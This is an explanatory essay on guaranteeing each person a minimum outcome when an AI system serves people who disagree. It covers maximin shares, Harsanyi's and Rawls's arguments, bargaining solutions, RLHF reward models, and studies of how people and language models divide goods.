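# Guaranteeing each person a minimum outcome when an AI system serves people who disagree

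## What it means to guarantee each person an outcome

An AI system that acts for several people needs a rule for when they want different things. It can choose the option with the largest total satisfaction, or it can look for the largest total only among options that give each person at least a stated minimum outcome. That minimum is called the person's benchmark, and the promise to meet it is called a guarantee, or floor. Each person's benchmark depends on their own preferences and the options available, not on how well anyone else does.

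Most of the ideas come from two fields, fair division and AI alignment. Fair division, a branch of economics and computer science, studies how to split things among people with different tastes. In *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace it to Steinhaus's 1948 work on cake cutting. AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, reached the problem much later. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that once a system's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it becomes a problem of social choice, which means combining conflicting preferences into one decision. This section starts with fair division because its definitions are more precise.

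### Three people and four goods

Suppose A, B and C must divide four goods. They cannot split any good or pay each other. Each person spreads 12 points over the goods to show how much each good matters to them.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A valuation is a function that gives a person's value for each set of goods. In the standard set-up, defined in the survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022), the empty set is worth zero and adding a good never makes a set worth less. Four goods form 16 sets, but twenty form more than a million, too many for a person to value one by one. Most work therefore assumes that valuations are additive, meaning that the value of a set is the sum of the values of its items. Under this assumption, A values goods 1 and 3 together at 11. The assumption fails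 for a left shoe and a right shoe, which are worth more together than separately. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang still adopt it in *Fair Enough* (2018), partly because people find it hard to state preferences over combinations.

Aggregate welfare is the sum (or average) of everyone's satisfaction. With additive valuations, it is easy to maximise by giving each good to whoever values it most. A gets goods 1 and 3, and B gets goods 2 and 4, each pair worth 6 + 5 = 11 to the person who receives it. The total is 22, but C gets nothing because, although C values every good, someone else values each one more.

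The proportional share is one benchmark that would protect C. It is the value a person places on everything, divided by the number of people. Here each person's share is 12 ÷ 3 = 4.

The other benchmark is the maximin share (MMS). Imagine that a person divides the goods into n bundles, knowing that they will receive whichever bundle they value least. The maximin share is the most they can secure this way. In symbols, for person i with valuation vᵢ,

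MMSᵢ = the maximum, over all divisions of the goods into bundles B₁, …, Bₙ, of the smallest of vᵢ(B₁), …, vᵢ(Bₙ).

A values only two goods at more than 1, so any division into three bundles includes at least one worth 1 or less to A. Putting good 1 alone, good 3 alone, and goods 2 and 4 together achieves a minimum of 1, so A's maximin share is 1. B's is also 1, by the same argument with goods 2 and 4 each in their own bundle. C values all four goods equally, and at least one of the three bundles must hold at most one good, so C's maximin share is 3, the value of a single good.

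None of these can exceed the proportional share of 4. Ezra and Garbuz (2026) point out in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* that the least valuable bundle in a division is worth at most as much as the average bundle, which is worth exactly the proportional share.

To bring C up to 3, someone has to give up one good. Moving good 1 or good 2 to C replaces a 6 with a 3 and lowers the total by 3. Moving good 3 or good 4 replaces a 5 with a 3 and lowers it by only 2. The highest total that respects all three maximin shares is therefore 20. To bring C up to 4, C needs two goods, because each is worth 3 to C and goods can't be divided. Moving goods 3 and 4 reduces the total the least, by 2 each, and leaves 18.

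| Aim | A receives | B receives | C receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 11 | 11 | 0 | 22 |
| Greatest total that meets every maximin share | 6 | 11 | 3 | 20 |
| Greatest total that meets every proportional share | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The middle row could equally well be 11, 6, 3, with B giving up good 4 instead of A giving up good 3. Either way, the person who gives up a good loses 5 points so that C can gain 3, and the guarantee does not determine whether that person should be A or B. The floor lowers the total by about 9% in one case and 18% in the other, but these figures apply only to this example. If C had valued one of the goods more than A and B did, the allocation with the greatest total might already have given everyone their maximin share.

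People have used this calculation in practice. Kurokawa and Procaccia helped build Spliddit, a free website for dividing things, and its method for goods originally maximised total welfare subject to the strongest fairness condition achievable in each case.

### What the promise contains

Babaioff and Feige (2022), in *Fair Shares*, suggest treating a benchmark as a contract between one person and the allocator. The person reports a valuation, and the allocator promises a bundle worth at least the benchmark by that valuation but can choose which one. Under a maximin-share contract, the allocator can fulfill its promise to C with any single good, and C has no claim to a second. C can check that the allocator has kept the contract without knowing what A and B wanted.

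The contract does not cover how a person's bundle compares with other people's. In the division worth 20, C values B's two goods at 6 and C's own single good at 3, so C may well envy B even though the allocator has kept the promise. On this basis, Lin and colleagues distinguish two approaches to fairness, one that compares people's bundles with each other and one that compares each bundle with a personal benchmark.

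An allocator who makes such a guarantee to everyone must be able to honour all the guarantees together. Ezra and Garbuz note that proportional shares fail this test with just two people and one valuable item. In that case, each person's maximin share is zero, because any division into two bundles leaves one empty, so any allocation meets both shares. Maximin shares do much better in general, although with three or more people there are cases in which no division meets them all.

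The economist Budish (2011), in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, proposed the maximin share while studying how to assign course schedules to students. Kurokawa and colleagues say it builds on concepts of Moulin's from 1990. The reasoning in the working version of Budish's paper (2008) starts from divide-and-choose, the old method in which one person cuts and the other picks. A divider facing hostile choosers makes the worst piece as good as possible. Budish also describes the share as what a person could secure from behind a "thin veil of ignorance", knowing their own tastes and what is available but not what the others want.

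Budish's example has two students and four courses with one seat each, nicknamed the big diamond, the small diamond, the pretty rock and the ugly rock. Each student may take two courses. One student values them at 70, 25, 3 and 2. That student's best division pairs the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty rock. The less valuable pair is worth 25 + 3 = 28, which is the student's maximin share. If the other student chooses both courses first and takes the diamonds, this student is left with rocks worth 5, so the benchmark rules out that procedure. With only one diamond and one rock, the benchmark would not help the student who got the rock, because the rock would be their full maximin share. Budish accepts that the criterion is somewhat pessimistic in this respect.

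### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Guaranteeing each person a maximin share is different from making the worst-off person as well off as possible, although the name suggests otherwise. Kurokawa and colleagues warn readers about this in a footnote, since "max-min fairness" in computer-systems research does mean maximising the smallest value that anyone receives. Making outcomes equal is a third aim. The four-goods example doesn't show how these aims differ, because the division 6, 6, 6 maximises the worst-off person's value, equalises everyone's value and meets every benchmark.

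A smaller case shows how they differ. Two people share four identical goods, and all four must go to someone. The first person rates each good at 10 and the second rates each at 1.

| Aim | Goods to the first person | Goods to the second person | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 4 | 0 | 40 and 0 |
| Meet both maximin shares | 2 | 2 | 20 and 2 |
| Make the worst-off person as well off as possible | 1 | 3 | 10 and 3 |
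| Make the outcomes as equal as possible | 0 | 4 | 0 and 4 |

Improving the position of the worst-off person gives the first person less than their maximin share of 20, and pursuing equality gives the first person nothing.

Whether any of this is sensible depends on what the 10 and the 1 mean. The second person may really get a tenth as much out of each good, or may just write smaller numbers. Three of the four aims depend on which is true, because they compare one person's numbers with another's. The maximin share avoids the question by measuring each person's guarantee on that person's own scale. If a person multiplies all their values by ten, their benchmark and the value of every bundle rise tenfold, so the same bundles remain acceptable. In the four-goods example, if C wrote 30 for each good instead of 3, maximizing the total would give C all four goods, but C's maximin guarantee would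 still be one good. The drawback is that a person in real need cannot use the benchmark to ask for more.

### One decision for everybody

Everything so far relies on giving different goods to different people, but much of what an AI system does can't be divided among people in this way. How readily a language model gives medical advice, or how it handles a contested political question, is a shared decision, meaning a single choice that applies to everyone.

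*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible responses. One gives every person a value of 2, and the other gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The average is 2 either way, so a rule based only on aggregate welfare ranks them equally. A floor of 1.5 for each person would exclude the second response. Someone allocating goods could compensate the people who received less with something else, but with a single response there may be nothing else to give.

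The maximin share has no direct counterpart here, because a person cannot divide a model's behaviour into bundles and take the worst one. A guarantee over a shared decision needs another benchmark, and usually a default outcome against which each person's gain is measured. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, consider a model that repeatedly picks one of two options, and measure each person's welfare as the gain over picking at random. They then maximise a weighted sum of these gains while limiting how much any individual or group may lose.

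### How a model learns what people prefer

In the four-goods example, each person wrote down a full set of numbers. Developers of language models rarely have such numbers. They have people's choices between pairs of answers, which they usually use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model that scores answers. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score those answers, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring ones more likely. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes training on worked examples of instructions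 and on problems with checkable solutions.

The scoring model is the reward model, a learned function that predicts how much people will like an answer. Developers commonly build it by adding a small final layer to a language model, which then outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. They train it on records of which answer a person chose and which they rejected for each prompt. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score for the whole population. Halpern and colleagues observe that this treats the people who judge the answers as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

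To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no natural zero. Promising somebody "at least" some amount requires a zero, so the default that sets it has to come from outside the data.

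A reward model fitted to everyone's choices doesn't measure aggregate welfare either. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, it ranks answers by how often a randomly drawn person prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking reflects how often people prefer an answer, but largely not how much they care. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, either because everyone is indifferent or because half strongly want the first and half strongly want the second. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases and the two answers get equal scores, even though in the second case either answer gives half the population something they strongly oppose.

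## The case for a minimum and the case for the greatest total

In the four-goods example, the division with the greatest total gives C nothing. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of choosing it anyway. He published one argument in 1953 and another in 1955, and restated both in a later essay, which Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Both arguments concern utility, a number that measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome.

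### Two arguments for adding up

The 1953 argument starts from what makes a judgement moral. Someone who prefers capitalism because it has made them a millionaire is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgement, Harsanyi says, they should choose between social systems as if they had an equal chance of occupying every position in each. On the standard theory, a rational person who knows the odds picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. With n positions, each has probability 1/n, so the expected utility is

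(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n,

which is the average utility in the society. Someone with an equal chance of being A, B or C would expect 22 ÷ 3, or about 7.3, from the division that leaves C with nothing. They would expect about 6.7 from the division that meets every maximin share and 6 from the equal one, so they would take their chances with the first.

The 1955 argument does without the imagined choice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with very little mathematics. It has three premises:

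- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking of gambles obeys them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is morally at least as good, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is called ex-ante Pareto, because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

The moral ranking must therefore go by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi adds a fourth premise, that the ranking treats people symmetrically, which makes the weights equal.

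The proof compares two gambles on a fair coin. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and a coconut is worth zero to both. In the first gamble, both get the fruit they like on heads and coconuts on tails. In the second, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut on heads, while Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets strawberries on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they like in both gambles, so by ex-ante Pareto the gambles are equally good. Half the moral value of pleasing both must therefore equal half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both equals the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

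A defender of guarantees has to reject at least one premise, and the coin tosses help show which. Suppose a coconut is worth less than the promised minimum. Under the first gamble, both people get at least the minimum half the time, while under the second, one of them falls short however the coin lands. Anyone who cares about what each person ends up with will prefer the first gamble, so they must reject ex-ante Pareto for gambles, though they can keep it for outcomes that are certain. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers and economists who take this view.

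The alternative is to promise each person a minimum expected utility, judged before the coin lands. This satisfies ex-ante Pareto but violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option cannot reverse their order. For example, if the floor is 2, option X gives two people 4 and 2, and option Y gives them 10 and 1, then X is chosen because Y falls below the floor, despite its greater total. If a coin toss then decides between each option and a third that gives both people 4, the expected values become 4 and 3 for X, and 7 and 2.5 for Y. Both now meet the floor, so Y is chosen for its greater total.

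Harsanyi would call this irrational, because he thought people should reason at least as carefully about society's interests as about their own. But the independence axiom also has the odd result that, when two people want a single item equally, tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists him among those who have disputed the theorem on distributional grounds. The theorem seems to show that guarantees require giving something up, but not that nobody should give it up.

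People also disagree about what Harsanyi's utilities measure. He infers them from the risks people will take. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, he concludes that winning matters to them at least a thousand times as much as losing the $5. Critics, including the philosopher John Rawls, reply that this may measure only a taste for gambling. The dispute matters for AI because developers use Harsanyi's theorem. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites it to justify summing users' utilities when training a language model, but specifies in a footnote that these are utilities over definite outcomes, not gambles. The theorem derives the sum from premises about gambles, so it gives that method less support than the citation suggests.

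### Arguments for a minimum

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, but gives them no probabilities. They judge each arrangement by its worst position, a rule called maximin, and so favour the one that does most for the least advantaged. In an essay in Sen and Williams, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that Rawls considers this caution rational when people have no objective basis for estimating the odds, some arrangements could leave them in a position they could hardly accept, and they can secure a minimum above which further gains matter very little to them. Rawls adds that people should only agree to what they could live with afterwards, and that pursuing the greatest average may require too great a sacrifice from those who lose by it.

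Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, objected that nobody could live by maximin. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a crash, so maximin rules it out however small the risk. He also imagined two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the cancer patient gets the drug. The rule would also put a tiny improvement for the worst-off person ahead of the most important interests of any number of others.

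These examples count more against maximin than against a guarantee. With one dose and two patients, each patient's maximin share is zero, so the doctor can treat whoever would benefit more. A guarantee also requires nothing more for a person who has reached the floor. It still has a smaller version of the last problem, because a tiny gain that lifts someone from just below their floor up to it takes priority over any loss to people who stay above theirs.

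Scanlon offers a different basis for a minimum. On this account, an act is wrong if rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon thinks Harsanyi's 1953 argument confuses what everyone could reasonably accept with what one self-interested person would choose given an equal chance of being anyone. Suppose one arrangement has the highest average utility but leaves a few people, the Losers, extremely badly off, while a second leaves nobody nearly as badly off. The self-interested person would choose the first. The Losers could still object, though Scanlon does not claim that their objection would always prevail. Its strength depends on how badly off they are, how much the second arrangement would improve their position, and how much other people would lose under it.

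This argument supports some minimum, but not clearly the maximin share. Scanlon weighs one person's burden against another's, which the maximin share never does.

The case for the maximin share is stronger if one person's utility cannot be compared with another's. Harsanyi thinks people make such comparisons all the time, for example when a family with one nut left at the end of a trip decides who needs it most. They imagine having the other person's tastes and circumstances, and assume that people are otherwise much alike. Harsanyi admits that no observation could test this assumption, but argues that people rely on the same one when they believe that others have feelings. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparison, using the economist Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive, while acknowledging that many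 modern economists reject it.

Even if this works within a family, an AI system that knows only a few choices made by each of millions of strangers has little basis for imagining their lives. The system can avoid this problem when setting each person's floor by using a benchmark on that person's own scale, but it faces the problem again when it looks for the greatest total among the options that meet every floor.

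### Two thought experiments about a powerful AI

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers a very powerful AI successfully built to do what billions of people want. The outcome depends on how the AI combines their wishes. Under a Condorcet rule, it picks any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option would win every vote, so the AI would carry it out. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would not risk a civil war over it, but a powerful enough AI removes that risk. Settling votes by lot would force the majority to negotiate, although it would also give bargaining power to people who want others harmed.

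A per-person floor prevents this outcome as long as the benchmark is better than being hurt as much as possible. Maximising the sum would usually prevent it here too. Among 100 people, if each of the 51 gains 1 from the harm and each of the 49 loses 100, the total falls by 4,849. The two rules differ when the minority is small. If a billion people each gain 1 from hurting one person, hurting that person raises the total unless they lose at least a billion. Harsanyi would avoid this by leaving sadism, envy and malice out of the sum, but somebody would then have to decide which preferences are malicious.

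Cederborg's other case is about adding utilities. To stop people gaining influence by writing bigger numbers, a designer can rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance across all the options before adding them. Bob gets a lot of power under this rule by giving one option the maximum score and every other option the minimum. If there are N options and Bob scores them 1 or 0, the standard deviation of the scores is about 1/√N, so rescaling it to 1 stretches the gap between Bob's favourite and the rest to about √N. For someone who scores half the options 1 and half 0, the standard deviation is ½, so the gap after rescaling is only 2.

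With a million options, Bob's gap is 1,000, which balances 500 such people who all want something else. Bob needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options to outvote eight billion of them. A powerful AI could have far more, because Cederborg counts every possible design for a successor AI as an option. Bob then wins even if everyone else considers the result the worst possible.

A floor protects everyone else from Bob, since any benchmark above their minimum rules out Bob's option. Giving Bob a floor as well is harder. If Bob's benchmark is even slightly above the minimum, only Bob's favourite option meets it, so no single option satisfies everybody. If the promise covers expected outcomes, a lottery can help, because a one-in-N chance of the favourite gives Bob an expected score exactly equal to Bob's average and barely lowers the others' expected scores. Otherwise, Bob's benchmark has to be something Bob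 scores at the minimum, such as leaving things as they are, and the promise guarantees Bob nothing more than that minimum.

Some people have proposed setting the floor at the status quo, so that an AI may take only actions that make nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that no action would qualify, because among billions of people someone will be worse off whatever the AI does, even if it does nothing. This seems most convincing if people's wishes about one another's lives count. A floor that covers only what happens to the person themselves is easier to meet, and comes closer to the protection Cederborg wants, which is for each person to have a real say in what the AI wants for them. In Cederborg's example, everyone except Dave would like Dave to stop enjoying cracking his knuckles. An AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave, whereas one that gives him a floor on how it treats him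 can leave him alone. By Cederborg's definition, though, the second AI no longer simply does what the group wants.

### Deep democracy

John (2025) is more hopeful about combining everyone's values, and in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* proposes aligning very capable AI to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". The process would count both how many people care about something and how much they care, so 51% could not simply overrule the rest. Whatever a person values, however unusual, would have some place in the future.

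An obvious reply is that this ideal is underspecified. Nearly everyone would like a process that responds deeply to all values, but an actual procedure has to trade some people's values against others', and the description does not say how. John likens the ideal both to bargaining theory and to a form of utilitarianism based on preferences, which can favor different outcomes. In the four-goods example, maximizing the sum of values leaves C with nothing. C would receive good 3 by rating it above 5, so the sum does respond to C's values, but it does not guarantee C anything. Bargaining theory often multiplies people's gains instead, a measure called Nash welfare. If receiving nothing counts as zero, the product is 0 for the division (11, 11, 0), 198 for (6, 11, 3) and 216 for (6, 6, 6), so Nash welfare selects the last. The result also depends on which default counts as zero. To keep John's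 promise that everyone's values will have a place, a procedure would need either a rule of this kind or an explicit minimum.

### Objections to floors

The floor reduced the total by 9% or 18% in the four-goods example, but it can reduce it far more. Suppose ten people share ten goods, and one person rates every good at 1,000 while the others rate every good at 1. The greatest total is 10,000, reached by giving that one person everything. Everyone's maximin share is one good, and giving each person one good yields 1,009, a loss of about 90%. A defender of the floor can reply that the large numbers may only reflect how one person uses the rating scale. If that person really does value the goods so much more, the loss is real, and the defender has to argue that the other nine should not be left with nothing for the sake of the tenth. Harsanyi's impression was that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism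 would recommend much the same thing in most situations, which suggests that cases this extreme are rare.

In an essay in Sen and Williams, Rawls compares a person who is content with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. If a floor guaranteed everyone the same level of satisfaction, the second person would get more resources. Rawls replies that people share responsibility for their tastes, and that those who have adjusted theirs to what they could expect should not have to give up resources for those who have not. The maximin share doesn't reward expensive tastes, because it is based on a division of the available items, and a person who values few of them gets a lower benchmark. Someone who values only one item has a maximin share of zero. That solves the problem Bob poses, but it seems harsh if the one item is a medicine.

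**Very large groups with small claims.** Suppose that bringing one person up to their floor gives them 10 but takes 0.01 from each of a billion others, all of whom stay above their own floors. The total falls by nearly 10 million, yet guaranteeing the floor still requires the change. Scanlon objects to the opposite fault in utilitarianism, which treats relieving the acute suffering of a few people as equivalent to bringing tiny benefits to enough others. But Scanlon only compares individuals' gains and losses and leaves open how numbers should count, so this is at best a partial reply. A benchmark on each person's own scale makes the problem worse, because it can't distinguish a trivial interest from a vital one. Rawls's solution is to limit what people can claim to a short list of things everyone needs, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income. An AI developer could do something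 similar by guaranteeing only certain kinds of outcome.

Counting more people as affected changes the benchmarks. If a fourth person joins the four-goods example, A's maximin share falls from 1 to 0, because A places no value on good 2. With a fifth person, everyone's share falls to 0, because one of the five bundles must be empty. A sum also depends on whom it includes, but an outsider with a small stake barely changes it, whereas a floor gives that outsider a full claim. Scanlon would include any being to whom it makes sense to justify an action. Things must at least be able to go better or worse for that being in ways comparable to a human life, and there must be something it is like to be that being. These conditions favour including animals that feel pain, and they exclude forests and ant colonies. A trustee could judge what to accept on behalf of those who cannot speak. The criteria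 help to decide who can have a claim, but they give little guidance on how far an AI system should look for people whom its decisions might affect.

### What people and language models choose

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people in the United States to choose one drink for two hotel guests to share. Each participant saw 20 tables showing how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one table, the third drink had the greatest total score, 15, and the lower of the two guests' scores for it was 4. The second drink had a total of only 13, but its lower score was 5, the highest minimum of the four drinks.

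The main experiment had 173 participants in five groups. Depending on the group, the instructions described a human manager, a robot manager, a robot serving friends, a robot serving strangers, or a situation in which the participant was one of the guests but did not know which. Gates and colleagues measured how far choices departed from random ones toward each rule. With a human manager, helping the worse-off guest scored 19.7 and the greatest total scored 11.2. With a robot manager, the scores were 16.7 and 10.7. Helping the worse-off guest also scored higher when the robot served friends or strangers.

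The group who did not know which guest they were came closest to the situation that Harsanyi and Rawls both imagine. Their choices gave 8.7 for the greatest total and 7.8 for the worse-off guest. A model fitted to the group's pooled choices put a weight of 0.48 on the greatest total and 0.52 on the worse-off guest, which gives neither philosopher much support.

In later experiments, participants chose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests, and tended to help whoever would be worse off over the whole series. This suggests that people may accept a poor outcome for someone in one decision if a later one makes up for it. The experiments did not directly test a guaranteed minimum, because no drink was worth zero or less to anyone and nobody had a personal benchmark. They also gave both guests' enjoyment on a common scale, which real systems rarely have.

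Language models showed a different tendency in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026). The researchers gave three models everyone's values for a set of goods and asked them to divide the goods "fairly", without defining the word. The computer-generated cases had between 2 and 10 people, with 200 cases for each setting. The researchers compared the models' divisions with the division that had the greatest Nash welfare.

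| | Lowest fraction of a maximin share that anyone received (average) | Total, as a fraction of the greatest possible (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18% | 94% |
| Greatest Nash welfare | 99% | 86% |

All three models came closer to the greatest total than the comparison method, but they left someone far below their maximin share. They did better on 4,835 real cases from Spliddit. Describing the goods as heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference.

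It isn't clear how much of this reflects a view about fairness. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and giving each good to whoever values it most is much easier than finding a balanced division. All three models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

The researchers also asked the models to meet a specific standard, under which nobody prefers another person's bundle once one good is removed from it. The models came closer to the standard when the prompt named it, but still fell further short as the conflict with the greatest total grew. When the prompt gave only the mathematical condition, without mentioning fairness or dividing goods, GPT-4o and Gemini no longer fell further short as the conflict grew, but Claude still favoured the greatest total.

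## How a person's minimum is defined

An allocator has to calculate a person's minimum before promising it. Bargaining theory, which studies how people with conflicting interests could agree, starts from the outcomes they can reach together and the default outcome if they do not agree. Fair division starts from a set of items and the number of people with a claim to them. Some of the resulting benchmarks use only a person's own numbers, while others compare numbers between people.

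### Gains over a default

Suppose two people can reach any point on the straight line between gains of (10, 0) and (0, 4), measured from the default. The points in between can be lotteries over the two endpoints. If (10, 0) has probability p and (0, 4) has probability 1 − p, the first person's expected gain is 10p and the second's is 4(1 − p).

The least demanding minimum is what each person would get by default, so that nobody loses by the agreement. Every point on the line meets it, including (10, 0), which leaves the second person with nothing. A stronger guarantee gives both people the same gain. Setting 10p equal to 4(1 − p) gives p = 2/7 and a gain of about 2.86 each. An allocator could instead make both people fall equally short of their best possible outcomes. This happens at about (7.14, 1.14), where each falls short by about 2.86.

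The mathematician John Nash proposed a different solution in 1950: choose the outcome with the greatest product of gains, called Nash welfare. Here the product is 40p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, so the gains are 5 and 2.

Now suppose the second person multiplies all their numbers by ten. The line then runs from (10, 0) to (0, 40), although the options are the same.

| Rule | Original gains | Gains after the second person's numbers grow tenfold (in the original units) |
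|---|---|---|
| Greatest sum | 10 and 0 | 0 and 4 |
| Equal gains | 2.86 and 2.86 | 8 and 0.8 |
| Equal losses | 7.14 and 1.14 | 2 and 3.2 |
| Greatest product (Nash) | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 |

The second person benefits from writing bigger numbers under the greatest sum and equal losses, but does worse under equal gains, because all three rules compare one person's points with the other's. The Nash solution needs no such comparison, since multiplying one person's gains by ten multiplies every product of gains by ten and leaves their order unchanged. A floor at the default also avoids the comparison, because a gain that is positive on one scale is positive on any other. But a floor of, say, 3 points above the default for everybody means something different for each person unless they all use the same scale.

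### A fraction of the best attainable gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rival to Nash's solution. It measures each person's gain as a fraction of the most that person could have gained:

(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ),

where uᵢ is person i's utility from the chosen outcome, dᵢ their utility from the default and aᵢ their utility from the best outcome available to them. With two people, the solution is the best outcome at which these fractions are equal. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten, or adding a constant to them, leaves the fraction unchanged. The rule could therefore work with Bradley–Terry scores, as long as someone supplies a default.

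In the example, the fractions are equal at (5, 2), where each person gets half of their best gain. Nash's solution gives the same answer only because the line is straight. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through a curved case, equivalent to dividing a pie between one person whose utility equals their portion and another whose utility is the square root of theirs. Nash's solution gives the first person two thirds of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 62%. The second person gets less than half the pie in both cases because a small portion already gives them most of their possible utility. So a benchmark on each person's own scale can still disadvantage people who are content with little. The formula above shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, like Nash's, does not depend on how each person's utility is scaled, although the paper mistakenly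 states that it does.

Unlike Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can change when options that nobody chose are removed. Suppose the line runs from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and both solutions give each person 50. A developer then bans every outcome that gives the first person more than 50. Nash's solution doesn't change. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the outcome moves to about (33, 67), because the first person's best attainable gain falls from 100 to 50. Developers often rule out options for safety or legal reasons, so this could matter in practice.

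Nash's solution has a different fault, which is that adding an option can leave one person worse off. Suppose two people can choose (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) or any lottery over these. Nash's solution and Kalai–Smorodinsky both give each person 75. If an option worth (100, 70) is added, Nash's solution selects it because the product of the two people's values is 7,000 rather than 5,625, and the second person loses 5. Kalai–Smorodinsky instead gives both people about 77. One of its axioms, individual monotonicity, rules out such losses when the best that the other person could get has not changed.

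Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, gives another reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Equal gains and equal losses are both natural ideas of fairness, so an arbitrator might want to guarantee each person the smaller of the amounts they would get under these two rules. In the first example, those minimums are 2.86 and 1.14. Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only rule that always provides these minimums for two people without comparing their scales. Rachmilevitch proves that no such rule exists for three or more people.

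The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions each select an outcome for the whole group, but both imply a minimum for each person. Suppose there are n people and no available outcome leaves anyone below the default. Choosing each person's favourite outcome with probability 1/n gives everyone, on average, at least 1/n of their best attainable gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes the smallest such fraction as large as possible, so it also guarantees at least 1/n. Nash's solution gives the same guarantee. If we divide each person's gain under any other available outcome by their gain under Nash's solution, the ratios add up to at most n. If Nash's solution gave someone less than 1/n of their best gain, their ratio at their favourite outcome would exceed n, which would break that limit.

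The result also depends on which decisions the allocator considers together. Suppose one decision can give the first person 10 or the second person 1, and another can give the first person 1 or the second person 10. An allocator that considers them separately settles each by a coin toss, so each person expects 5.5 in total. If it considers them together, it can give both people 10.

### Choosing the default

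A reader of John's essay on deep democracy gave an example of how much the default matters. Under one worldview, everyone's suffering matters, and under another, only what happens nearby matters. Compared with the status quo, option A is better by 2 for the first worldview and 10 for the second, while option B is better by 4 and 6. The worst possible outcome is 10,000 below the status quo for the first worldview but only 2 below it for the second.

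| Default | Option A | Option B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 20 | 24 |
| Worst possible outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 10,004 and 8 | 120,024 | 80,032 |

Nash welfare favours B when gains are measured from the status quo and A when they are measured from the worst outcome. From the status quo, moving from A to B doubles the first worldview's gain, which outweighs the 40% drop in the second's. From the worst outcome, the same move raises the first's gain by only 0.02% and cuts the second's by a third. If A and B are the only options, Kalai–Smorodinsky also switches from B to A. Measured from the status quo, the worse-off worldview gets 50% of its largest possible gain under A and 60% under B. Measured from the worst outcome, it gets almost 100% under A and 67% under B. The sum of gains favours A in both cases, because changing the default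 shifts every option's total by the same amount.

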